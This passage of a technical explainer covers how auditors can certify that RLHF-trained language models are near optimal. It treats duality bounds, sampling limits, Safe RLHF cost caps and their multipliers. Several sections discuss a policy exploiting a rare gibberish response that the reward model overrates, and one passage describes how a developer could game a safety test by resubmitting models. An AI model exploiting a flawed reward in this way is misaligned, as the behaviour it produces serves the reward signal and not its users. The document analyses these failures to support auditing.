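| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.318 | 0.901 |

The audited policy has an average reward of 1.1 and a KL penalty of 0.2579, so its value is 0.8421. Since $Z=0.5+0.4e+0.1e^2=2.3262$, the best attainable value is $\ln Z=0.8442$. The reference policy has a value of 0.6, so training has closed 99% of the gap to the optimum.

For the Gibbs policy, the adjusted reward of every response is $\beta\log Z$. Conversely, if every response has the same adjusted reward, the policy is the Gibbs policy. If two responses have different adjusted rewards, a policy can gain by moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one, so all adjusted rewards must be equal at the optimum. In the table, B has the lowest adjusted reward, and the audited policy gives B too often.

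An auditor can compute a response's adjusted reward from its score and its log-probabilities under the two models, without knowing $Z$. Two responses to the same prompt are enough to prove that a policy is not optimal. Under an optimal policy, the difference between their rewards must equal $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios, because $\beta\log Z$ cancels (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*).

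Adjusted rewards also give a dual bound. If the policy gives every response some probability, the average of $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over the policy's responses is exactly $Z$. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so $\beta\log Z$ is at most the largest adjusted reward. In the example, this proves that no policy is worth more than 0.916. The resulting duality gap of 0.074 is about 35 times the true gap. The bound needs no estimate of $Z$, but it does require the largest adjusted reward over all possible responses.

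The reward must come from outside the audited model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to the RLHF recipe, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ as the model's implicit reward. With that reward, the adjusted reward is zero for every response, whatever the policy. Every model, even a badly trained one, is therefore exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so a certificate of that optimality would be worthless.

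### One response in a million

We now add a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 20. D might be a string of gibberish that the reward model greatly overrates. It adds $10^{-6}\times e^{20}\approx485$ to $Z$, which raises the best attainable value from 0.84 to about 6.19. The new Gibbs policy produces D 99.5% of the time.

Suppose the audited policy has left D's probability at one in a million. Its value has barely changed, but its optimality gap has grown from 0.002 to 5.35. An auditor who draws 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of never seeing D. Without D, all the adjusted rewards in the sample lie between 0.78 and 0.92, and the policy looks nearly optimal.

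In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show that estimating $Z$ by sampling from the reference policy takes roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ samples. For A, B and C alone this is 1.3, so a handful of samples already gives a fair estimate. With D it is about 900,000. With far fewer samples, the estimate will very probably be too low. They also warn against using the spread of the sample to decide when to stop. In the example, the spread is small until D is sampled, so this rule could end the sampling too early.

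Even at the critical size, the error can shrink slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, uses the same theorem to derive an error that falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples.

A low cap on the reward greatly reduces the number of samples an auditor needs. If none of $n$ independent samples from the reference policy scores above 2, the auditor can be 95% confident that the policy's total probability of producing such responses is below about $3/n$. If rewards can go up to 20, those responses could still add $3e^{20}/n$ to $Z$. To show with the same confidence that they raise the best attainable value by less than 0.01, the auditor needs about 60 billion samples, even if the rest of $Z$ is known exactly. If the developer had capped rewards at 5, about 19,000 samples would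 be enough. The number of samples needed depends on the cap divided by $\beta$, so a weak KL penalty makes the audit harder in the same way as a high cap.

By contrast, a single response can prove that a policy falls short. Every term of $Z$ is positive, so for any response $y$

$$\beta\log Z\;\ge\;r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

For D, the right-hand side is $20-13.8$, or about 6.18. Anyone who finds D, perhaps by deliberately attacking the reward model, can prove with two numbers that the best value is at least 6.18. Checking this bound takes one run of each model and requires no statistical estimation.

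If D is gibberish, though, an auditor relying on a correct certificate would reject the audited policy, which gives sensible answers, and accept one that outputs gibberish almost every time. The audited policy is better for users because its training failed to find the optimum. Developers have seen real models exploit their reward models, but the example relies only on arithmetic. In Korbak and Perez's terms, the inference is poor and the modelling is worse. The sensible response to the large gap is to repair the reward model and then certify again.

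### A training loss that equals the gap

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the test on adjusted rewards into a training method, GGPO. Their setting is mathematics problems where a program checks the answer and the reward is 1 or 0. The model that generates the responses, which they call the *behaviour policy* $\pi_{\text{beh}}$, is often a slightly older copy of the model in training. For each prompt, the loss is

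$$J=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{beh}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{beh}}}\big[R(y)\big].$$

When the behaviour policy is the audited policy, the first term is $\beta\log Z$ and the second is $V(\pi)$, so the loss equals the optimality gap. An ordinary training loss does not show this gap.

When the two policies differ, the gap is at most $C\,J$, where the *coverage factor* $C$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{beh}}(y)$ over all responses. If the auditor in the three-response example has only responses from the reference policy, the loss is 0.0022 and the largest ratio is 3, for response C. The bound is then 0.0067, about three times the true gap. The coverage factor can be much larger for long responses. If the audited model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the behaviour policy does, the ratio is about 21,000. Zhang and Zhang also prove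 a bound that depends on the total token-level mismatch instead of the largest ratio, but it needs further assumptions. An auditor with access to the model can avoid the problem by drawing fresh responses from it.

Finite samples remain a problem even with fresh responses. GGPO computes its loss on small groups of responses to the same prompt, eight by default. Zhang and Zhang prove that the expected loss of a group never exceeds the loss for the full distribution. The expected loss is zero for a group of one and approaches the full value as groups grow. With response D included, the gap is 5.35, but the expected loss for groups of eight is only about 0.002. Averaging over more groups of eight cannot correct this shortfall because it arises within each group, so the groups have to be larger.

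The same blind spot affects difficult problems with accurate rewards. GGPO uses $\beta=0.01$ by default. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training has not changed the model's answers to it. The best attainable value for this prompt is about 0.86, which requires solving the problem almost every time, while the model's value is practically zero. A group of eight responses will almost certainly contain eight failures with identical adjusted rewards, so its loss will be zero, just as it would be if the model were optimal on that problem. Here the certificate would correctly require the rare response, but the formula can distinguish a rare correct proof from a rare exploit only through the reward.

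An auditor can't use the loss from the training log either. Zhang and Zhang's guarantees apply to the raw loss on unfiltered groups, but training rescales the loss and keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. The guarantees also depend on the number of independently drawn prompts, which extra responses to old prompts do not increase.

Zhang and Zhang also use the loss to support a more modest claim. Instead of comparing the model with the best possible policy, they compare one response from the model with the best of $K$ responses from the behaviour policy. For groups of at least $K+1$ responses and a reference policy equal to the behaviour policy, the shortfall in average reward is at most

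$$\beta\log m+C\,L_m,$$

where $m$ is the group size, $L_m$ the expected group loss averaged over prompts, and $C$ now a coverage factor that holds for every prompt and every policy under consideration. With $m=8$ and $\beta=0.01$, the first term is 0.021. A model with zero loss would therefore succeed on a single attempt at least as often as the behaviour policy does in the best of seven, minus about 2 percentage points. This claim is easier to support with samples, because a one-in-a-million response hardly ever appears among seven attempts.

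The method also trains good models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small open models. GRPO is a standard method, and AGRO, a close relative of GGPO, minimizes the variance of the adjusted rewards.

| Model | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (three runs) | 42.6% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (one run) | 55.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The smaller GGPO model's accuracy with a single answer was higher than the untrained model's rate of getting at least one of four answers right (38.6%), and almost as high as its rate with eight answers (47.4%). Training on old data did little harm to GGPO, which still scored 46.4% when the behaviour policy stayed fixed for 128 updates at a time, while GRPO fell to 39.0% and AGRO lost 4.2 points. But these figures measure accuracy, and a model can improve a lot on a benchmark while remaining far from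 its optimum.

GGPO's success depends partly on replacing the reference policy with the current model every 160 updates, which complicates any certificate. The smaller model scored only 33.0% when it kept the original reference throughout. Each replacement changes the optimum, and Zhang and Zhang show that $T$ rounds that each reach their optimum have the same effect as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/T$. Their runs of 8,000 updates contain 50 rounds, which would correspond to a penalty of 0.0002 instead of 0.01. A certificate therefore has to name the reference policy. Otherwise, a company could truthfully certify that its model is near the optimum for $\beta=0.01$ without saying that the reference is a recent copy, even though the model has drifted as far from the original as a penalty 50 times weaker would allow.

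### Estimating log Z from both sides

A dual bound requires an upper bound on $\log Z$, but sampling tends to give lower bounds. The average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over samples from the reference policy is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but its logarithm underestimates $\log Z$ on average.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) tightens the lower limit and adds an upper one. The method generates many responses in parallel, one token at a time. After each token it drops unpromising responses and copies promising ones, guided by a learned *twist function* that predicts how well a partial response will turn out. Weights correct for this selection, so the estimate of $Z$ is right on average even if the twist function is poor. For the upper limit, the procedure is repeated with one exact sample from the Gibbs policy included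 and never dropped. The logarithm of the estimate is then, on average, at least $\log Z$.

In the simplest version, with one response at a time and the audited policy as the sampler, both limits are averages of the adjusted reward. For A, B and C, the average is 0.8421 over the audited policy and 0.8464 over the Gibbs policy. The true value, 0.8442, lies between them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic, which ordinary sampling generally failed to find. When a twist function guided the choice of each token, the two limits met after orders of magnitude fewer samples.

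They then used the limits to measure how far several trained policies were from their targets. The divergences below are optimality gaps for $\beta=1$, so a perfect policy would score zero. PPO is the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, and DPG is another way to train the policy. The last column uses a twist function they trained with their own method.

| Task | PPO | DPG | Twist function |
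|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| One-star product reviews | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Filling in missing text | 19.4 | 13.3 | 23.9 |

These are direct measurements of the optimality gap in fine-tuned language models, though the models are tiny by current standards. PPO had the smallest gap on toxic stories, but on product reviews its gap was nearly twice that of the best method. An auditor who saw only PPO's reward curve could not have told these two cases apart.

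However, the limits hold for the average over many runs, and any one run can give a limit on the wrong side of the true value. This risk is easy to control for the lower limit. If an estimate of $Z$ is never negative and is right on average, it is at least 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. Subtracting $\log 20$, or about 3, from the logarithm of the estimate therefore gives a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence.

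The upper limit has no such safeguard, because it depends on an exact sample from the Gibbs policy. If D is included, that sample would be D 99.5% of the time, so an auditor who could draw one would already have found the exploit. An auditor who unknowingly sampled from the Gibbs policy for A, B and C alone would report an upper limit of 0.8464 when the true value is 6.19. Zhao and colleagues could get exact samples on the toxicity task by generating stories until one qualified, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

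The two-sided approach goes back to *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015), in which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams used it to test statistical models. They could draw exact samples only for data simulated from the model itself, and knew of no way to get accurate upper limits for real data. They also reported that very different estimators can agree closely, with high confidence, and still be far from the truth. So two audit firms could independently arrive at 0.84 and both miss D.

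An upper limit that needs no exact sample comes from Zhang and Zhang's derivation of their loss. For any number $\nu$ that the auditor fixes in advance,

$$\beta\log Z\;\le\;\nu+\beta\big(Z\,e^{-\nu/\beta}-1\big).$$

For A, B and C, $\nu=0.8$ gives 0.8452, close to the true value of 0.8442. The right-hand side contains $Z$ rather than $\log Z$, so a sample average estimates it without bias. With D included, the estimates would still be right on average, but nearly all of them would be misleading. Almost every audit would miss D and report about 0.85, and the rare audit that found D would report an enormous number.

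### Exact certificates for small decision problems

Exact certificates exist for decision problems with few enough states to list. In a *Markov decision process*, a decision maker picks an action in each state, and chance determines which state comes next. Engineers use these models to study communication protocols and other systems, for example to find the lowest achievable probability of failure.

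Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, certify these answers with one number per state. We can read their first example as a machine that is safe, undecided or broken. When it is undecided, one action makes it safe, leaves it undecided or breaks it, with a probability of one third each. The other action always breaks it. The certificate assigns the states 0, ½ and 1. For the undecided state, the checker computes what the better action gives:

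$$\tfrac13\cdot0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot1=\tfrac12.$$

This value is at most the number in the certificate, and the other two states pass a similar check. A theorem then guarantees that some strategy keeps the probability of a breakdown at or below ½. The guarantee covers runs of any length, even though the checker computes only one step ahead from each state.

For a lower limit, the certificate must also include a limit on the number of steps to the broken state. The one-step equation isn't enough on its own, because a state that only leads back to itself satisfies it with any number, even 0.9, although the machine never breaks from there.

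Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They added certificates to Storm, an established tool for analysing these systems, and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with upper and lower bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Rounding errors made many certificates from Storm's ordinary floating-point method invalid, and checking them also exposed bugs in the new code. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for a system with about a million states. For systems with more than ten million states, Storm usually failed to produce a certificate within the 15-minute limit. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to questions that combine several requirements.

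A language model fits this framework, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Zhao and colleagues give the matching one-step equation for the KL-penalized objective. It leads to an exact certificate for $\beta\log Z$, which consists of a number $U$ for every partial response $s$, such that

$$U(s)\;\ge\;\beta\log\sum_{t}\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid s)\,e^{U(s,t)/\beta},$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens and $U$ is at least the reward for every complete response. Working backwards from the end, $U$ for the empty response must be at least $\beta\log Z$. Unlike the sampling methods, this certificate would have to account for D.

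It would also have to cover every partial response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token texts, a thousand times more than the size at which Storm usually timed out. Setting every $U$ to the highest reward the reward model can give always produces a certificate, but in the example with D, this proves only that no policy is worth more than 20.

Exact certificates are realistic when the model must choose from a short list of responses. If a fine-tuned model acts as a content filter that answers only "allow", "block" or "escalate", then $Z$ has three terms for each input, and the auditor can compute the optimality gap for that input exactly, apart from rounding. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs to test.

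### The best policy and the best this network can represent

The value $\beta\log Z$ is the maximum over all possible policies, including ones that no network of the audited size could represent. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving one answer may worsen another.

Suppose two prompts have the same two possible responses, the reference policy gives each response half the time, and $\beta=1$. Response A has a reward of 1 and B has 0 on the first prompt, and the rewards are swapped on the second. The best value for each prompt is 0.62. If the network can't distinguish the prompts, its average reward is 0.5 whatever policy it learns, and any departure from the reference policy adds a penalty. The highest value it can reach is therefore 0.5, which it gets by matching the reference policy. This is 0.12 below the optimum, and further training can't reduce the gap.

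A small gap to $\beta\log Z$ is enough for an auditor to conclude that the model is near its optimum, since a policy close to the best of all policies is also close to the best that its network can represent. A large gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the developer trained the model badly or that the network is too limited. Zhang and Zhang bound the expected group loss of a trained model using separate terms for these two causes. With high probability, that loss is at most four times the lowest loss within the class of models, plus twice the remaining optimization error, plus a term that shrinks with more data. But nobody knows the lowest loss within the class for a real language model.

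Other theoretical results assume that the network can represent the best policy. Under this assumption, Han and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the optimality gap after DPO training. Their gap is measured in true human reward, and it arises because the developer has only a limited number of comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with the KL penalty, halving the gap takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much, provided that the target gap is small enough and the reference policy covers the possible responses well. These results predict how well a training method will do under stated conditions, but they do not give an auditor a number to check for a particular model.

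A large gap may come from the network's architecture or from its training, and the auditor needs witnesses again to tell which. The objective is concave in the probabilities, which is why its maximum has the simple formula $\beta\log Z$, but it is not concave in the weights. The auditor can look for witnesses by training challengers on the same prompts, reward, reference policy and $\beta$. If a challenger with the same architecture reaches a clearly higher value, the original training fell short of what the architecture allows. If only larger networks do, the architecture is probably the limit, although a better set of weights for the original network could still exist.

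## Certifying safety constraints and reading their prices

The certificates so far concern a single score. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something dangerous, and a single reward model has to trade them off inside one number. A method called Safe RLHF separates them. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the developer trains a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harmfulness, then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. With the KL penalty included, the problem is

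$$\max_\pi\; V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le k,$$

where $V$ is the same objective as before, $c$ the cost model's score and $k$ the cap. Some papers set a floor on a harmlessness score instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

### The price of a cap

We return to the example with responses A, B and C, without the rare exploit. C has the highest reward. We now give C a cost of 1 and A and B a cost of 0, so the expected cost is the probability of giving response C. Without a cap, the best policy gives C 31.8% of the time and has a value of 0.844. Suppose the developer caps the expected cost at 0.1.

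The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. Subtracting $\lambda c$ from the reward gives $r-\lambda c$, and the formula from the previous section then gives the best policy and its value. We choose $\lambda$ so that the best policy just meets the cap. A and B together contribute $0.5+0.4e=1.5873$ to $Z$. For C to have a probability of 10%, it must contribute a ninth of that, or 0.1764. With $\lambda=0$ it would contribute $0.1e^2=0.7389$, so $e^{-\lambda}=0.1764/0.7389=0.2387$ and $\lambda=1.433$.

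The resulting policy gives A 28.3% of the time, B 61.7% and C 10%. Its average reward is 0.8165 and its KL penalty is 0.1058, so its value is 0.7107. The cap lowers the best attainable value by 0.134.

| Cap | Probability of C | Multiplier | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31.8% | 0 | 0.844 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.810 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1.43 | 0.711 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.18 | 0.622 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.83 | 0.510 |

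The multiplier, here 1.43, is the reward, net of the KL penalty, that the developer gives up per unit of tightening. Lowering the cap from 0.10 to 0.09 should therefore reduce net reward by about 0.014, and the exact reduction is 0.015. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because the multiplier rises as the cap gets tighter. Banning C altogether would reduce net reward by 0.249, compared with the 0.143 that a constant multiplier would give.

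A cap of 0.40 has a price, or multiplier, of zero because the best policy stays below it anyway. This is *complementary slackness*: at the optimum, either the policy reaches the cap or the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is zero, removing the constraint would not change the best attainable value.

### A certificate in two parts

As in the background section, the multiplier also gives a dual bound. Adding $\lambda$ times the unused allowance cannot lower a compliant policy's value, so that value is at most the highest such total over all policies:

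$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big]+\lambda k.$$

In the example, $D(1.433)=0.5674+0.1433=0.7107$, which equals the value of the policy above, so the duality gap is zero. Any other nonnegative price gives a valid but looser bound. For instance, a price of 1 proves that no compliant policy has a value above 0.720.

The duality gap of a compliant policy splits into two parts. Write $\pi_\lambda$ for the best policy at price $\lambda$. Then

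$$D(\lambda)-V(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)+\lambda\big(k-\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\big),$$

with the KL term averaged over prompts. The first part measures how far the policy is from the best one at that price, and the second measures the unused allowance. Suppose a company submits a policy that gives A, B and C 30%, 62% and 8% of the time. It is worth 0.679, which is 0.031 below the bound. Of this, 0.029 comes from the unused allowance and only 0.003 from the distance to $\pi_\lambda$. The model is slightly more cautious than the cap requires, and it is otherwise well trained.

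The checker has to test compliance before it compares values. The policy audited in the previous section has a value of 0.842, above the bound of 0.711, but only because it gives response C 30% of the time.

### Finding the price before training

The original Safe RLHF method adjusts the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ together, raising $\lambda$ when the model is too harmful and lowering it when the model is safer than the constraint requires. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed that the developer can find $\lambda$ before fine-tuning, because $D(\lambda)$ depends only on the reference policy and the two scores. $D$ is also convex, with one variable per constraint. Their method collects responses from the reference model, scores them, finds the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$, and then fine-tunes the language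 model once with the combined reward.

The method relies on the known result that the smallest dual value equals the best attainable value if some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). In the example, a policy that never gives response C satisfies the condition. On a poster about the work, Huang and colleagues list "no optimality certificate" among the problems with earlier constrained methods.

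Huang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to find the multiplier. They required the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. As they raised the margin from −1.4 to 5.4, the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 2.0. The multiplier was positive even at −1.4, a margin that allows safety to get worse, so by complementary slackness, optimizing only for helpfulness would have lowered the safety score by more than 1.4. The fine-tuned models' safety improvements were close to the predictions and nearly satisfied the constraints.

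The estimated price stabilized with about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it tended to be too high, especially for strict margins. An auditor who estimates $D$ from samples also faces the rare-response problem described in the previous section, because $D$ contains the logarithm of the same kind of sum.

Methods that adjust the policy and the price together can also drift away from the solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which one player picks $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to lower it. The solution is for both to pick zero, but if both repeatedly take small steps in their preferred direction, they circle it and move further away. With a step size of 0.1, after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as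 far from the solution as when they started. For such methods, theory usually guarantees only that the average over all steps is near the solution, but developers deploy the last model. Li and colleagues add a prediction of the next step to each update and prove that the last policy then converges to the optimum. Their proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability, and a trained policy that can take any set of probabilities. For a real network, they prove only that training gets close to the optimum, within a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

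The last multiplier in a training log may therefore be far from the best one. The certificate is still valid, because $D(\lambda)$ is a valid bound for any multiplier, and the auditor can search for a better one without retraining.

Limits on which policies a network can represent matter more when there is a constraint. Suppose a network could represent only two policies, one worth 1 with a cost of 0.3 and the other worth 0 with no cost, and ignore the KL penalty. With a cap of 0.1 on cost, only the second policy complies, so the best attainable value is 0. But the dual bound is at least 0.33 at any price, which is the value the company would get by randomly using the first policy a third of the time and the second otherwise. The set of all policies includes such mixtures, but a single network may be unable to represent them.

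*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difference. Its method alternates between fine-tuning the model at the current price and updating the price. The paper bounds the difference between the best value over all policies and the dual value computed from policies the network can represent. It also bounds how far the trained model can fall short on the reward and the constraints when the price is nearly optimal. These results show that the method finds an optimal constrained policy up to an error caused by the network's limits. As in the unconstrained case, an auditor would need to know the size of that error for the model in question.

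### When the scores are uncertain

So far we have taken the two scores as given. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) ask what can be guaranteed about the true preferences behind them. In their setting, one group of people supplies comparisons for the main reward, and a second, protected group does so for another reward. The policy should maximize the first group's reward while keeping the second group's average reward above a floor.

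Their guarantee for a trained policy depends on how wrong the learned scores can be. Suppose that in our example the reward is accurate to within 0.1 and the cost to within 0.02. The policy's true expected cost is then at most 0.12. Its true value is at most 0.034 below that of the best compliant policy, with 0.005 of that coming from the reward error and 0.029 from the cost error. The cost error contributes more, even though it is smaller, because the bound scales it by the multiplier. An auditor can therefore also read a high multiplier as a sign that the result is sensitive to errors in the cost model.

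A developer can tighten the cap by the possible error, here from 0.10 to 0.08. The policy then respects the original cap even in the worst case, but the best attainable value falls from 0.711 to 0.680. Latham and Moharrami give an algorithm for this whose result is provably feasible with high probability. If it can't certify that any policy meets the tightened constraint, it stops without returning one.

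The assumptions are demanding. The true rewards must be weighted sums of known features, such as those of a frozen language model. The developer must also be able to compute exact averages over the policy's responses, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text. The guarantee covers only the average over a fixed set of prompts, not any particular prompt or response.

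They tried the approach on about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The policy only had to choose between two given responses, maximizing safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. It raised the average helpfulness score from −0.887 to −0.648, within 0.001 of the floor, and met the floor on about 7,000 test examples.

Latham and Moharrami point out that these learned scores do not measure anyone's true welfare. The guarantees would also have been very weak. The fitted weights had a length of about 116, and with a limit that large, the basic error bound is no better than the trivial one, which lets each score be wrong by up to 232. Helpfulness improved by only 0.24. Latham and Moharrami also derive a sharper error bound, which may do better.

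In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) present two algorithms that don't use fitted reward or cost models. At each training step, people compare whole conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether single conversations are acceptable. Liu and colleagues prove that both algorithms approach the best constrained policy at a known rate, even for conversations of unlimited length. But the proof requires a known rule linking people's true preferences to their answers. It also requires a policy with a separate setting for every action in every situation, which is impractical for a language model because there are far too many possible conversations.

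They also use a limit on the multiplier that an auditor could apply as a quick check. If a known policy is worth $V_0$ and stays below the cap by a margin $\rho$, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between the best constrained value and $V_0$, divided by $\rho$. In the example, the best policy that never gives C is worth 0.462 and has a margin of 0.1. The optimal multiplier is therefore at most $(0.711-0.462)/0.1$, or about 2.5, so a company that reported an optimal multiplier of 5 would be wrong.

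### Testing a cap on new prompts

An auditor may care less about the optimum than about whether the finished model respects the cap. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a statistical test of this into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately stricter constraint. It then scores the model's responses to the reserved prompts and computes an upper limit on the expected cost:

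$$\text{average cost}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ is the number of reserved prompts, $s$ the standard deviation of the costs and $t$ a factor set by the desired confidence. If this limit exceeds the cap, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model that breaks the cap is at most $\delta$, which the user chooses.

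In our example with $\delta=10\%$, a model that gives response C exactly 10% of the time respects the cap but would fail the test about nine times in ten. The optimal constrained policy uses the whole allowance, so it is likely to fail. A model that gives C 9% of the time would typically pass with 4,000 reserved prompts (an upper limit of 0.096) but fail with 1,000 (0.102). The developer can use the multiplier to estimate that this safety margin reduces value by about 0.015.

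The proof assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples unless rare, extreme cases dominate the costs. If the costs have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality removes the need for this assumption but requires a wider margin. For 4,000 prompts and costs between 0 and 1, the margin would be 0.017 instead of about 0.006. The guarantee also requires users to send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

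In 30 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\delta=10\%$, the full HC-RLHF procedure never returned an unsafe model. This barely supports the claim that it fails at most 10% of the time, since zero failures in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the runs did not show whether the test catches unsafe models. In another experiment, with single runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest of five caps and HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

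A company could defeat the test by repeating it. An unsafe model has up to a 10% chance of passing, so a company that submitted ten unsafe models, each tested on fresh prompts, could have a 65% chance of at least one passing. The auditor should keep the reserved prompts and count every attempt.

### Harm hidden in the average

A cap on expected cost lets a model behave very badly on a few prompts if it behaves well on the others. Optimization encourages this because each unit of cost carries the same penalty on every prompt, so the best policy gives harmful responses where they earn the most reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines the same problem in simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, where a policy can keep its average cost within the limit while a small fraction of episodes far exceed it.

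In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study fine-tuning a safe model for a new task. Their loss for each safety prompt measures how much less likely the model has become to give a known safe answer. They prove that limiting the average loss still allows frequent failures. For example, if the average loss is limited to 0.1, 9% of prompts can each have a loss above 1. They therefore limit the share of prompts whose loss exceeds a threshold.

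A yes-or-no count has no slope for the training algorithm to follow, so the method replaces it with a smooth function that never undercounts. In the main experiments, which allow 5% of prompts to lose more than 0.1, this amounts to capping the average loss at 0.005 while counting prompts that improved as zero. This is still an average, but gains on easy prompts can no longer offset losses on others. The method outperformed existing defences on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. It guarantees the limit only if each step uses exact values for the whole safety dataset, but in practice training uses small samples.

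The certificate described above still covers some limits on rare harm. If every response above a harm threshold has cost 1 and every other response has cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of a harmful response, and $D(\lambda)$ applies unchanged. The certificate does not cover a limit on the share of prompts that got worse, because that share is not an average of fixed costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses a stricter condition that compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's, so that high costs become less likely.

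### What a published multiplier tells an auditor

A company that published its multipliers would reveal which constraints affected the result. A multiplier of zero could mean that the model was already safe enough, that the cap was too loose, or that the cost model failed to detect the harm. The company would gain most by relaxing the constraints with high multipliers, so the auditor might examine their cost models first.

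The auditor can also check the figure against the finished model. At the optimum, the adjusted reward from the previous section, minus $\lambda$ times the cost, is the same for every response to a prompt. Two responses with different costs therefore reveal the price:

$$\lambda=\frac{R(y)-R(y')}{c(y)-c(y')}.$$

For the submitted policy of 30%, 62% and 8%, comparing C with A gives 1.71 and comparing C with B gives 1.66. Both are close to 1.68, the correct price for a cap of 0.08. For the policy audited in the previous section, the same comparisons give −0.01 and 0.12, as expected for a model whose training ignored the cost. Estimates from real models would be noisier, and the auditor would need many pairs. The check follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tried it on a deployed model.

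Multipliers from different companies are not comparable unless their scores use the same units. If a developer multiplies every cost and the cap by ten, the policy stays the same but the multiplier falls from 1.43 to 0.143. The zero point matters just as much, because subtracting a constant from every cost leaves the cost model's fit to the comparisons unchanged but makes any fixed cap easier to meet. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, which leaves only the comparisons, and these do not determine what their cap of zero means. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an improvement over the reference model, which a constant shift does not affect.

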